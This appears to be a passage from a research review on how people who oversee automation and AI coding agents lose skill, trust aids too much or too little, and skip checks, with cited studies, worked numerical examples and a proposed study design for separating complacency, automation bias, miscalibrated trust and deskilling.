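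Ordinary learning also complicates a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single centre. They found no decline in colonoscopies without AI, and doctors with high detection rates improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls this robust evidence against deskilling, but mentions that some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI system. (The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although all 19 were experienced.)

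A comparison group can help with this problem if the groups are large enough. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. But the study followed only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. It also concerns learning a skill, so it provides little evidence about keeping one.

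### Experiments on learning and effort

Randomly assigning who gets the aid makes any later difference between the groups much easier to attribute to the aid. The randomised experiments published so far are short, and most measure what people learn while they practise.

In a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, the students mentioned earlier practised high-school mathematics with a language model. They did better during practice than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on the exam. Both groups were still learning the material, so the result shows that the AI users learned less, not that they lost anything they already knew. A version of the model that guided students instead of giving complete answers did less harm.

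Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar failure to learn among 52 software engineers. Lenharo reports that half of them did a coding task with an AI assistant, and all then took a quiz on what they had learned. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors, the ability a code reviewer needs most.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that also measured effort. In the first, adults worked through 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant that already had the solutions. Both groups then did three more problems unaided. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

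That comparison was unfair to the AI group. To stay in the analysis, people had to solve at least three of the first 12 problems, and the AI group could simply ask the AI for the answers. The analysis kept 97% of the AI group but only 74% of the control group, so it had probably removed more of the weaker participants from the control group. In the second experiment, everyone first took a short test without AI, and the researchers used it to decide whom to exclude. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% for the AI group and 77% for the control group), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

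The third experiment used reading comprehension. After five questions with or without AI, the AI group solved 76% of the remaining three and the control group solved 89%. The AI group skipped 8% and the control group 1%, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. Of the questions they attempted, the AI group got about 83% right and the control group about 90%, so skipping accounts for roughly half the gap.

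These results are good evidence that a short session with AI can make people do worse immediately afterwards, but they aren't evidence of deskilling, because adults don't forget how to read in 13 minutes. The control groups had more practice at working alone, and the AI groups skipped more questions and may have tried less hard on the ones they attempted. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so people lost no money by giving up. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested people as soon as the AI was gone, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

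In an experiment with logic puzzles, AI users improved, but possibly by less than they would have alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people put objects in order according to a set of clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to AI hints, then alone again. People lost points for each hint, and the researchers varied how many. From the first phase to the last, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those who lost more points per hint by 1.66, and those who lost fewer by 1.32.

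Nearly everyone improved, so this is not deskilling. The evidence for reduced learning is also weak, because the difference in learning between people with cheap hints and people without AI passed only a lenient statistical test. Accuracy in the last phase was about the same in all three groups, but people who had had cheap hints were slower. People who spent more of their time working before they asked for a hint improved more, while the number of hints they requested had no clear relationship with improvement. However, people chose for themselves when to ask, and those who worked alone for longer may have been more motivated.

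The puzzles also show why an evaluator can't infer unaided ability from aided work. When Wu and colleagues predicted last-phase scores from middle-phase scores, the predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for people who hadn't.

People seem to learn more when they are reminded what their requests for help mean for their learning. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 people practised fraction arithmetic and then took a test without AI. While practising, most of them had a language model that gave complete answers only on request. Some of these people saw feedback between problems on how much help they had asked for and what that implied for their skills. The feedback roughly halved the odds that people would request a complete answer and raised the odds of success on the test by about 50%. If 60% of answers would have been right without the feedback, about 69% would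 be right with it. A second approach, which gave more points for answers reached with less help, had no detectable effect on either outcome. Despite the title, this is again an experiment on learning rather than on the loss of existing skills, since people were tested on what they had just practised.

An aid doesn't always get in the way of learning. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Margondai and colleagues, who cite both reviews, suggest that generative AI might be different because it can take over the reasoning as well as the calculation, but they regard this as a hypothesis with little support so far.

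### Accountants and pilots

The long-term evidence comes mostly from older kinds of automation. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. Lenharo reports that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks when the system was taken away. This case fits the definition of deskilling better than any of the AI experiments, because the accountants had lost something they used to know. The study doesn't show how quickly they forgot, or how much a little practice each year would have helped.

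Aviation has more detailed evidence. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) examined how well airline pilots who rely on cockpit automation retain their flying skills. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, the pilots' manual control remained largely intact, but they had become worse at keeping track of the flight, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, and their minds wandered more. The skills that declined most were therefore those most like code review. But mind-wandering and losing track of a flight are partly temporary lapses in attention, and a pilot who is paying full attention may still know how to diagnose a failure.

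Manual skill also appears to depend on practice. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a hand-flown precision approach, a guided descent towards the runway. Gan and Gan report that recent flight practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. This suggests that a long career doesn't protect a skill that someone has stopped using. It doesn't prove that practice made the difference, because pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often.

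### Estimating how much skill people keep

Knowing that skills fade doesn't tell a team how often its reviewers need to practise. Gan and Gan propose estimating this from repeated unaided tests, using the equation

later skill = q × earlier skill + gain from practice and training.

Here q is the share of their skill that a person keeps from one test to the next. If tests are a month apart and q is 0.9, a reviewer who gets no practice keeps 90% of their skill after one month and 0.9⁶, or about 53%, after six.

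One measure of skill is the square of a person's unaided d' minus the squared d' of people without the relevant training. It uses squares because, in the underlying model, combining independent sources of evidence adds their d'² values, not their d' values. Reviewers who object to half of the faulty changes and 5% of the sound ones have a d' of 1.645, so their d'² is 2.71. If untrained people have a d'² of 0.25, the reviewers' skill is 2.46.

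An evaluator estimates q by testing the same people several times without the aid and recording how much practice and training they get between tests. The evaluator then uses a regression to find the values of q and of the gain from practice that best predict the later scores. Planted errors can serve as the test items.

This method can mislead because people who do well on the first test partly by luck usually score lower on the next one, even if their skill hasn't changed. People who were unlucky usually score higher. In a simple regression, the lucky group's drop looks like a loss of skill.

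The error can be large. Suppose the reviewers' average skill is 2.46 and their true skill varies with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a test of 100 faulty and 100 sound changes adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.8, which is Gan and Gan's estimate for a test of that size. True differences then account for 1 / (1 + 0.8²), or 61%, of the variation in the first scores. If q is really 0.9, the regression will estimate it as 0.9 × 0.61, or about 0.55, so reviewers who lose 10% of their skill will seem to lose 45%. Because the group's average has fallen by only 10%, the regression will also show a false gain of about 0.9 points per person to make up the difference. The team may attribute that gain to its training programme.

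Gan and Gan solve this by splitting the first test into two halves and scoring them separately, since luck on one half is unrelated to luck on the other. In the example, reviewers who score one point higher than others on half B score about 0.44 points higher on half A and about 0.39 points higher on the later test. Luck on half B lowers both figures by the same proportion, so dividing 0.39 by 0.44 removes the error and gives a q of about 0.9.

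Even with the correction, a small test is imprecise. In Gan and Gan's example, people lose 0.37 points of skill in one period, less than half of the random error in a single test. If everyone lost about that much, a study would need around 75 reviewers, each tested twice, for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. A smaller team can wait longer between tests, so that there is more loss to detect.

The regression alone also can't establish that practice preserves skill, because people who enjoy difficult code may both practise more and improve faster. Gan and Gan suggest introducing the aid to different teams in random order and testing everyone without it at intervals. They also suggest assigning extra training at random to see whether it prevents a decline. None of the studies described here has combined random assignment with repeated unaided tests over months.

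### Rules that require practice

Some regulators require recent practice. In the United States, an airline pilot may not serve on a type of aircraft without having made at least three take-offs and landings in it in the previous 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

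Counting shifts or landings is simple, but it measures opportunity to practise, not ability. If nothing goes wrong, an operator can work all seven shifts in a quarter without practising fault diagnosis. The annual test and the simulated emergencies cover some of what the count leaves out.

A recommendation to practise is even weaker if nobody records whether people do. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in routine flights and training, because constant use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying. It also could not easily determine how often they flew manually, so it had little way of knowing whether its advice had worked.

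Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules for people who check AI systems' work. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take a regular unaided test, and work under supervision for a time if they fell below the minimum. The team would base that minimum on the share of faults it needs people to catch, rather than just picking a number of hours.

The minimum also has to allow for the time retraining takes. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill each month without practice, and new training takes four months to have any effect. If the automated checks reviewers normally depend on stop working, the team has to get through the current month and the next three with the skill it already has. Without practice, reviewers will have about 73% of their starting skill in the last of those months, so to meet the required level then, they need to start at 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37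 times that level.

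## Whether the four are separate or one phenomenon

A reviewer who trusts a coding agent too much may check its work less, believe its account even when the code contradicts it, and eventually lose the skill to find its mistakes. If complacency, automation bias, miscalibrated trust and deskilling always rose and fell together, a team could measure whichever was easiest to record and use it to estimate the others.

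The best-developed argument for combining any of the four concerns complacency and automation bias. Researchers mostly studied these two separately until 2010, when Parasuraman and Manzey argued in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that both are overlapping results of how people allocate attention.

### The attention model

Parasuraman and Manzey started from what complacency and automation bias have in common. Both affect experts as well as novices, and neither goes away with simple practice or instructions. Omission errors, which researchers had counted as automation bias, also look just like the missed failures in complacency experiments. In both cases, the aid doesn't signal a problem and the person doesn't notice it.

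Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that commission errors also depend on attention, even though these errors had seemed different because the person acts on bad advice. People who followed a false diagnosis in AutoCAMS, the spacecraft simulation, had often not looked at the contradictory readings or not taken them in.

In their model, a person's initial tendency towards complacency depends on their attitudes to technology and on how reliable and consistent the aid is. Workload, tiredness and motivation influence whether this tendency affects attention. If it does, the person looks at the raw evidence less often, or looks without processing it properly, and loses track of what is happening. Nothing goes wrong while the aid works, but when it fails, the person misses the problem or follows the wrong output.

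The model also has two feedback loops. Each time inattention does no harm, the person learns that they can get away with it, and the tendency grows. When they experience a failure, the tendency shrinks. In the AutoCAMS experiments, people did check more after seeing the aid fail, but they didn't check noticeably less as its successes built up.

Attention cannot explain why someone discounts evidence they have taken in. If a reviewer has read the function for withdrawing access and can say correctly what it does, but approves the change anyway, the explanation has to concern how they weigh evidence. They may assume the agent knows about other code that makes the change safe. The model also leaves out deskilling, and it treats trust as one influence on complacency rather than as the same thing.

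### What would show that two things are distinct

If complacency and automation bias are distinct, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Skitka and colleagues found that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, which suggests that complacency and automation bias are distinct. This single result is weak evidence, though, because the test of omission errors may have been too coarse to show a small improvement. The evidence would be stronger if another treatment reduced omission errors but not commission errors.

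In experiments with AutoCAMS, false diagnoses and missed alarms during training improved different kinds of checking. If such separate effects indicate separate phenomena, complacency includes at least two.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared the two phenomena more directly in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Participants controlled a simulated process with an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials. Then, without warning, it gave wrong advice to one group and no advice to another. Wickens and colleagues treated the harm from wrong advice as automation bias and the harm from missing advice as complacency. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which reduced it modestly and slowed people down.

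The experiment shows that a wrong aid can do more damage than an absent one, but a single habit of not looking at the evidence could explain both results. Someone with this habit will accept a wrong diagnosis but has to look at the evidence when the aid gives none. Each participant met only one kind of failure, so the results can't show whether the people most prone to one error were also most prone to the other.

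In another test, two measures of the same thing should correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of something else. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed this test in 1959 and called it a multitrait-multimethod comparison because it measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods.

More than one method is needed because measures of the same kind can agree for reasons unrelated to the trait. In a study that Verí reviewed, scores on a test of AI knowledge correlated at 0.58 with scores on another such test, but at only 0.04 with people's ratings of their own AI literacy.

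Suppose a team measures complacency and automation bias in two ways each. For complacency, it logs what reviewers open and asks colleagues how thoroughly each reviewer checks. For automation bias, it measures how often reviewers abandon a correct verdict after a false assurance from the agent, and asks colleagues how easily each reviewer gives way to the agent. The table shows invented correlations for three possible results.

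| Measures compared | Two separate things | One thing | Colleagues' ratings reflect a general impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency: records and ratings | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Automation bias: records and ratings | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Complacency and automation bias, both from records | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Complacency and automation bias, both from ratings | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Complacency from records, automation bias from ratings | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

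If colleagues simply think well or badly of each reviewer, their two ratings will agree closely, as in the last column. A team with only the ratings would see a correlation of 0.70 and conclude that complacency and automation bias were the same thing. Real results would probably be less clear-cut than any of these columns, since two distinct things can correlate if they share a cause.

No published study appears to have measured all four causes of overreliance in the same people, let alone measured each in two ways. Most of the evidence concerns trust and either checking or reliance. Studies usually measure how much people trust an aid rather than whether that trust is justified.

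### Do people who trust an aid check it less?

The Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published in 1993, includes items such as whether people feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Higher scores went with fewer detected automation failures, but only among high scorers. In that group the correlation was −0.42, so differences in score accounted for about 18% (0.42²) of the variation in detection. If the scale measured a general tendency to miss failures, scores should have predicted detection among low scorers too.

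Merritt and colleagues argue that the older scale focuses mainly on trust. They wrote ten new statements about using and monitoring automation under a heavy workload, and 475 people responded to them online. Responses to the monitoring statements did not correlate with the older scale, even though both are meant to measure a tendency towards complacency. Only the monitoring statements predicted how often people said they would check automation in imagined situations, with a correlation strength of 0.42. What people said they would do may differ from what they would actually do.

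Experiments that recorded both trust and monitoring have had mixed results. In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson found that trust was no higher in the conditions where people monitored worse. In 2007, Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo found that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less effectively, but only in pooled data. Pooling alone can create such a link. Suppose one group has a very reliable aid, trusts it highly and misses most of its rare failures, while another group has a poor aid, distrusts it and catches most of its failures. In the combined data, higher trust will go with more missed failures, even if the two are unrelated within each group.

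*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected correlations between people's stated trust in an aid and how much they used or agreed with it. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15. A published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), adds that making an aid more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance.

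Noisy measures make correlations look smaller than they are. The usual correction is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Reliability here means how consistently a measure ranks people when they take it again. If a trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and a measure of reliance only 0.4, the square root of their product is 0.6. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.15 by 0.6 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.25, which would still be far too weak to treat trust and reliance as interchangeable.

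These correlations compare different people, but the same person may still rely on an aid more when they trust it more. That may be why Srinivasan and Thomason found a strong association when they related each trust rating to what people did on the next question.

Patton's average correlation between trust and monitoring was −0.14. One of the four results behind it came from a study where people had to request extra information, and more trusting people requested more. Without that result the average is −0.31, but it comes from only 41 people in two studies, the smaller of which had six participants. Weighting each result by its number of participants gives about −0.27.

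Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three experiments and also found that people looked at the automated task less if they had more trust in how well the automation performed. Trust based on how the automation worked, or on why its designers had built it, had no such association.

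Recent studies of AI users mostly find weak links or none. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 frequent chatbot users whether they generally trusted the chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation was 0.01. Without the five people who gave the same answer to every question, it was −0.12 (confidence interval −0.28 to 0.04). Someone who ticks "agree" throughout appears both trusting and careful, which can hide a tendency for trusting people to check less. The survey also used only one question for each attitude or habit and relied on self-reports.

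Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, recorded how much seventeen military aviators used automation while doing several simulated flight tasks at once. Automation was available for each task. Neither their general trust in automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to follow prompts to use it when their mental workload was higher. The study was small and could have missed a modest effect of trust, and people can use automation and still check it.

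In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who thought an AI system was more competent were somewhat more likely to rely on it. But the researchers found no evidence that trust explained how the system's warmth or personalised content affected reliance.

Trust and reliance can diverge because reliance also depends on convenience and effort. A student in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI "terrible at math", and students also described relying on it at 2 a.m. because they had no other help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They corrected fewer errors if they had a more favourable attitude to AI, but also if making a correction took extra work. The extra work is no reason to think the AI is more accurate, so people can accept more errors without trusting it more.

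People who trust the agent more probably check somewhat less on average, but the relationship is too weak for a team to replace a log with a trust questionnaire, or to assume that a reviewer who checks too little trusts the agent too much.

### How one problem can lead to another

Distinct problems can still cause one another. A reviewer who trusts the agent reads fewer changes, gets less practice at finding faults, and becomes worse at it. The reviewer then finds fewer faults per check, so checking becomes less worthwhile. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described part of this process as an irony of automation, because automation removes the routine work that prepares people to handle its failures.

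The process can also feed back into trust. Suppose ten in every 100 changes an agent makes are faulty. A reviewer who reads them all and recognises 80% of faults will find eight, and may conclude that the agent is 92% accurate. If the reviewer reads only half and assumes the rest are sound, they will find four on average and put its accuracy at 96%. If lack of practice then reduces the share of faults they recognise to 50%, they will find only 2.5 on average, and the agent will seem 97.5% accurate. The agent is still 90% accurate, but nothing will correct the reviewer's estimate unless the missed faults cause visible trouble later.

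Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often use people's responses to improve AI systems, so if those people approve bad work, training may reinforce it. Their argument draws on separate pieces of evidence, and no study has yet followed the same people from misplaced trust through reduced checking to a loss of skill.

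Gan and Gan illustrate the later part of the chain with a simulated organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. Practice keeps the staff skilled but costs money, so the organisation chooses the amount that minimises the combined cost of training, practice and missed errors. They compare the results for three checkers.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
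|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The best checker raises error detection to 99.3% while it works, but leaves staff able to detect only 21.5% of errors when it first fails. They recover most of the difference within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding their skills immediately.

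The calculation uses sensitivity (d'). Untrained people have a d'² of 0.25, and the skill staff retain with the best checker adds 0.48, so their d' without the checker is √0.73, or 0.85. If staff object to 5% of sound items, they detect 21.5% of faulty ones without the checker. The working checker adds 16 to d'², which raises d' to about 4.1 and detection to 99.3%.

While that checker works, one more unit of skill would raise detection by only about 0.2 percentage points. With the least informative checker, which adds 2.25 to d'², it would raise detection by about ten points. Practice therefore looks hardly worthwhile once the checker is very good. That may be true even on average, because over a long simulated history the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the best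 checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other.

Nobody in the simulation is complacent or trusts the checker too much. The managers bear the full cost of missed errors and know that skills will fade, and the model doesn't include automation bias. Deskilling can therefore happen in principle without the other three, although they may speed it up in practice.

Two problems can be distinct even when one causes the other. A reviewer may lose skill because they trusted the agent and stopped reading its changes, but skill can also decline for other reasons. If the team then shows the reviewer the agent's true error rate, they may start reading every change again that afternoon, but they could need months of practice to recognise the faults they used to catch.

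## A study design that tells the four apart

A reviewer can trust an agent too much, skip checks and lose skill in the same year, so a study has to measure each of these in the same people. Researchers have already used most of the necessary methods separately. For example, Skitka compared how people responded to identical events with and without an aid, and Manzey and colleagues compared people who had an aid with a group that worked manually. The design below combines such methods for a software company whose teams are about to start using an AI coding agent.

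The study begins with an unaided test before the company introduces the agent. Reviewers look for planted faults in changes that colleagues wrote, without an AI-written description or an AI reviewer. If the company skips this test, it can't distinguish a reviewer who has lost a skill from one who never had it.

The company then gives the agent to half of its teams, chosen at random. For a year, reviewers on those teams check the agent's changes as part of their normal work. The evaluator plants faults among the changes to measure how many errors reviewers miss, taking the precautions described in the section on planted errors. The review tool records which files reviewers open and which tests they run, so the evaluator can distinguish faults they never looked at from faults they looked at and approved.

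Every month, reviewers estimate what share of the agent's changes are faulty. Without these estimates, the evaluator can't tell whether people who skip checks believe the checks are unnecessary.

Towards the end of the year, reviewers judge matched pairs of changes, one with the agent's description and one without. The matching rules out the possibility that reviewers miss more faults in the agent's work than in other work only because the agent's faults are harder to find.

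Finally, everyone takes a second unaided test, including the teams that never had the agent. Without those teams for comparison, the company couldn't attribute a drop in scores to the agent. Gan and Gan propose a version in which every team eventually gets the aid, in random order. Managers may find that easier to accept, but the comparison group shrinks as the study goes on, and the analysis has to account for anything else that changes over the same months.

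### Four reviewers with the same score

Suppose the agent gets 10% of its changes wrong. Four reviewers each receive 200 changes, 20 of them faulty, and each approves 12 of the faulty ones. A full check takes 15 minutes and normally catches 80% of faults. Half of the changes would each lose the company 10 hours if wrong, and the other half would each lose it 50. Each half contains 10 of the faults.

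Reviewer A knows the agent's error rate but checks only the high-loss half, and catches 8 of the 10 faults in it. Reviewer B checks everything and catches 8 of the 20 faults. When matching faults come without the agent's description, B catches 16 of 20.

Reviewer C thinks the agent gets only 1% of its changes wrong. C also checks only the high-loss half and catches eight faults. Reviewer D checks everything and still catches only eight. In the unaided test, D now catches eight of 20, down from 16 a year ago, while reviewers on the teams without the agent still catch about 16.

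| Measurement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught in the agent's changes | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Reviewer's estimate of the error rate | 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Changes worth checking at the true error rate | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Changes worth checking at the reviewer's estimate | 200 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Changes the reviewer checked | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
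| Faults caught unaided now | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Faults caught unaided a year ago | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Cause | Complacency | Automation bias | Miscalibrated trust | Deskilling |

### Why A and C need two baselines

A and C checked the same 100 changes, so their logs are identical. The evaluator can tell them apart only by working out how much each should have checked, using the cost rule from the section on measuring checks.

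At the true error rate, checking a low-loss change saves an average of 0.10 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 hours, and checking a high-loss change saves 4 hours. Both are well above the 15 minutes a check takes, so all 200 changes are worth checking. At C's estimate of 1%, the savings are only 0.08 hours (about 5 minutes) and 0.4 hours (24 minutes), so only the high-loss half is worth checking.

A and C each skipped 100 checks that they should have made under the first baseline, so an evaluator who used only that baseline would call both complacent. Under the second baseline, A still skipped 100 checks but C skipped none, so C's mistaken belief accounts for all of C's missing checks. A's missing checks need another explanation, such as boredom or the fact that someone else bears the loss.

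An evaluator who used only the second baseline would make a worse mistake, because C would look like an exemplary reviewer. The checks that C skipped would have taken 25 hours and saved the company about 80 hours.

Economic models of AI-assisted work separate belief from reality in the same way. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers decide how to use an AI based on the success rate they believe it has, but the quality of the result depends on the true rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on the time AI saves, predicts that people who trust a model too much will work faster but do worse work. A manager who only timed C's reviews would see 25 hours saved and might conclude that the agent was a success.

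The company can test its diagnosis by telling both reviewers the true error rate. If the diagnosis is right, C should start checking the low-loss changes, while A, who already knew the rate, should carry on as before. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that telling people an AI's accuracy may help those who misjudge it, while those who judge it correctly but don't act on that belief may need better incentives or a clearer display.

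C may not believe the figure, so the evaluator has to ask for a new estimate before drawing any conclusion. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of how people check an AI assistant and what they learn from checking, includes this requirement. If people hear an error rate but don't change their opinion of the assistant or check more, that isn't evidence that beliefs have no effect on checking.

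C's belief is also unlikely to last, because C expected about one fault in the 100 changes and found eight. In the same model, people revise their opinion of the assistant whenever they learn whether it was right, so C should soon check more. The reviewers therefore give a new estimate every month, and the evaluator should compare each month's checks with the estimate the reviewer held at the time.

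### The order in which to test the explanations

For each reviewer who approves too many faults, the evaluator can work through four questions.

1. Can the reviewer find such faults without the aid? If not, the evaluator compares the score with the reviewer's earlier one and with the teams that had no agent. A fall that those teams don't share is deskilling. If the score was always low, the reviewer never had the skill.
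2. Did the reviewer make the checks that were worth making at the true error rate? Only checks that could have exposed a fault count.
3. If not, did the reviewer make the checks that were worth making at their own estimate? Any shortfall from this lower standard is complacency. The gap between the two standards is due to miscalibrated trust.
4. When the reviewer properly checked a kind of fault that they can find unaided, did they still approve more of those faults when the agent vouched for the change? If so, the cause is automation bias.

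Ability comes first partly because the baseline depends on it. D's checks now catch only 40% of faults, so checking a low-loss change saves 24 minutes instead of 48. This still exceeds the time the check takes, so D is right to check everything.

Automation bias comes last because the other causes can look like it, including a wrong belief about the error rate. Suppose a reviewer notices something odd in the code that is 20 times as common in faulty changes as in sound ones. If 10% of changes are faulty, this one has about a 69% chance of being faulty. A reviewer who thinks only 1% are faulty would put the chance at about 17%, and might approve the change despite weighing the evidence correctly.

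People do seem to weigh advice this way. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that participants gave an AI's recommendations more weight if they believed the AI was more accurate. B's estimate of the agent's error rate is correct, so B has no such reason to give its recommendations extra weight. A real reviewer with C's beliefs would probably miss more than two of the ten faults they looked at, because the same mistaken estimate would affect both what they checked and how they judged it.

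### Reviewers with more than one problem

Most real reviewers won't fit neatly into one column of the table. Suppose reviewer E catches only four of the 20 faults. E's unaided score has fallen from 80% to 60%, while the teams without the agent have stayed at 80%. E also thinks that 1% of the agent's changes are faulty. At that rate, only the high-loss half is worth checking, and E checks 80% of it, including eight of its ten faulty changes. E then objects to four of those eight, or 50%, rather than the 60% expected from the unaided score.

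E appears to have all four problems. The missed faults can't be divided among them in fixed percentages, because each problem's share depends on where the calculation starts. If E checked everything, the decline in skill would make E miss four more faults out of 20, but it adds only 1.6 misses among the eight faulty changes that E actually checks.

It is more useful to ask how many faults E would catch if the company solved one problem and left the others alone.

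| What the company corrects | Faults E would catch, on average |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| E's estimate of the error rate | 8 |
| E's lost skill | 5.3 |
| The checks E skips despite thinking them worthwhile | 5 |
| E's deference to the agent | 4.8 |
| All four | 16 |

Correcting the estimate helps most and is probably also the easiest remedy. This calculation assumes E would still make 80% of the checks E considers worthwhile. The evidence that E defers to the agent is very weak, since the difference between 50% and 60% of eight faults is less than one fault.

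Measuring several causes together can also change how large each one appears. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed how 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more from the AI, but the relationship was weak. It was about twice as strong when Martin compared radiologists who judged their own accuracy equally well. More accurate radiologists tended to judge their accuracy better, and better judgment went with larger gains, which had partly hidden the link between lower accuracy and larger gains.

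### Does the reviewer use the aid's evidence?

Gan and Gan propose a further check for aids that judge cases themselves, such as a scanner that rates how suspicious each code change looks. If the person's evidence and the aid's evidence are independent, and the person makes full use of both, then

aided d'² = unaided d'² + the aid's own d'².

The squares arise because the best way to combine two sources is to weight each by its sensitivity. Suppose the average evidence from faulty and sound changes differs by 1.645 for the reviewer and 2.5 for the scanner, with a standard deviation of 1 for each source. After weighting, the combined difference is 1.645² + 2.5² = 8.96, and the combined standard deviation is the square root of that number, 2.99. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives a combined d' of 2.99, whose square, 8.96, is the sum of the two squared sensitivities.

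In Gan and Gan's simulation from the previous section, the intermediate checker raises detection from 50% to 91.1%. People object to 5% of sound items in both cases, so their d' rises from 1.645 to 2.993 and their d'² from 2.71 to 8.96. The gain of 6.25 equals the checker's own d'², which means that these people use everything the checker offers. (The match is exact because the simulation assumes it.)

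Now suppose that people with the checker detected only 80% of errors, with the same false-alarm rate. Their d'² would be 6.2, which is 2.8 less than the formula predicts and almost exactly what the checker scores alone. This could happen because people deferred to the checker, but it could also happen if the checker had already taken into account everything they noticed. Their own judgement would then add nothing, however carefully they formed it.

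To test for overlap, an evaluator can give the same cases to the checker alone and to people alone, and count the errors that both miss. In this example, people miss 50% of the errors and the checker, at the same false-alarm rate, misses about 20%. If their evidence were independent, both would miss the same error about 10% of the time. If that figure were 18%, their evidence would overlap a good deal, perhaps because some errors are hard for both to detect.

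Besides reducing what an aid adds, overlap can make decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that this can happen when the AI is weak and people treat evidence they share with it as two separate confirmations. For example, a reviewer might read that the tests passed and then count the agent's confidence as a further reason to approve, even though the agent relied on the same tests. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, earlier research found that radiologists ignored this kind of overlap.

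A shortfall can also come from relying on the aid too little. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked people to judge whether images made of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. An aid that was right 93% of the time, with a d' of 3, gave its answer before each image appeared. Unaided participants had a d' of about 2, so ideally combining their judgments with the aid's would have produced a d' of √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. With the aid they reached only about 2.6, which is lower than the 3 they would have reached by copying its answer every time.

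The participants knew how accurate the aid was, but they overruled it too often. After it gave an answer, they shifted their threshold in its favour only about half as far as they should have. An evaluator who looked only at the shortfall in their scores might have warned them against deferring to the aid, which would have lowered their scores further.

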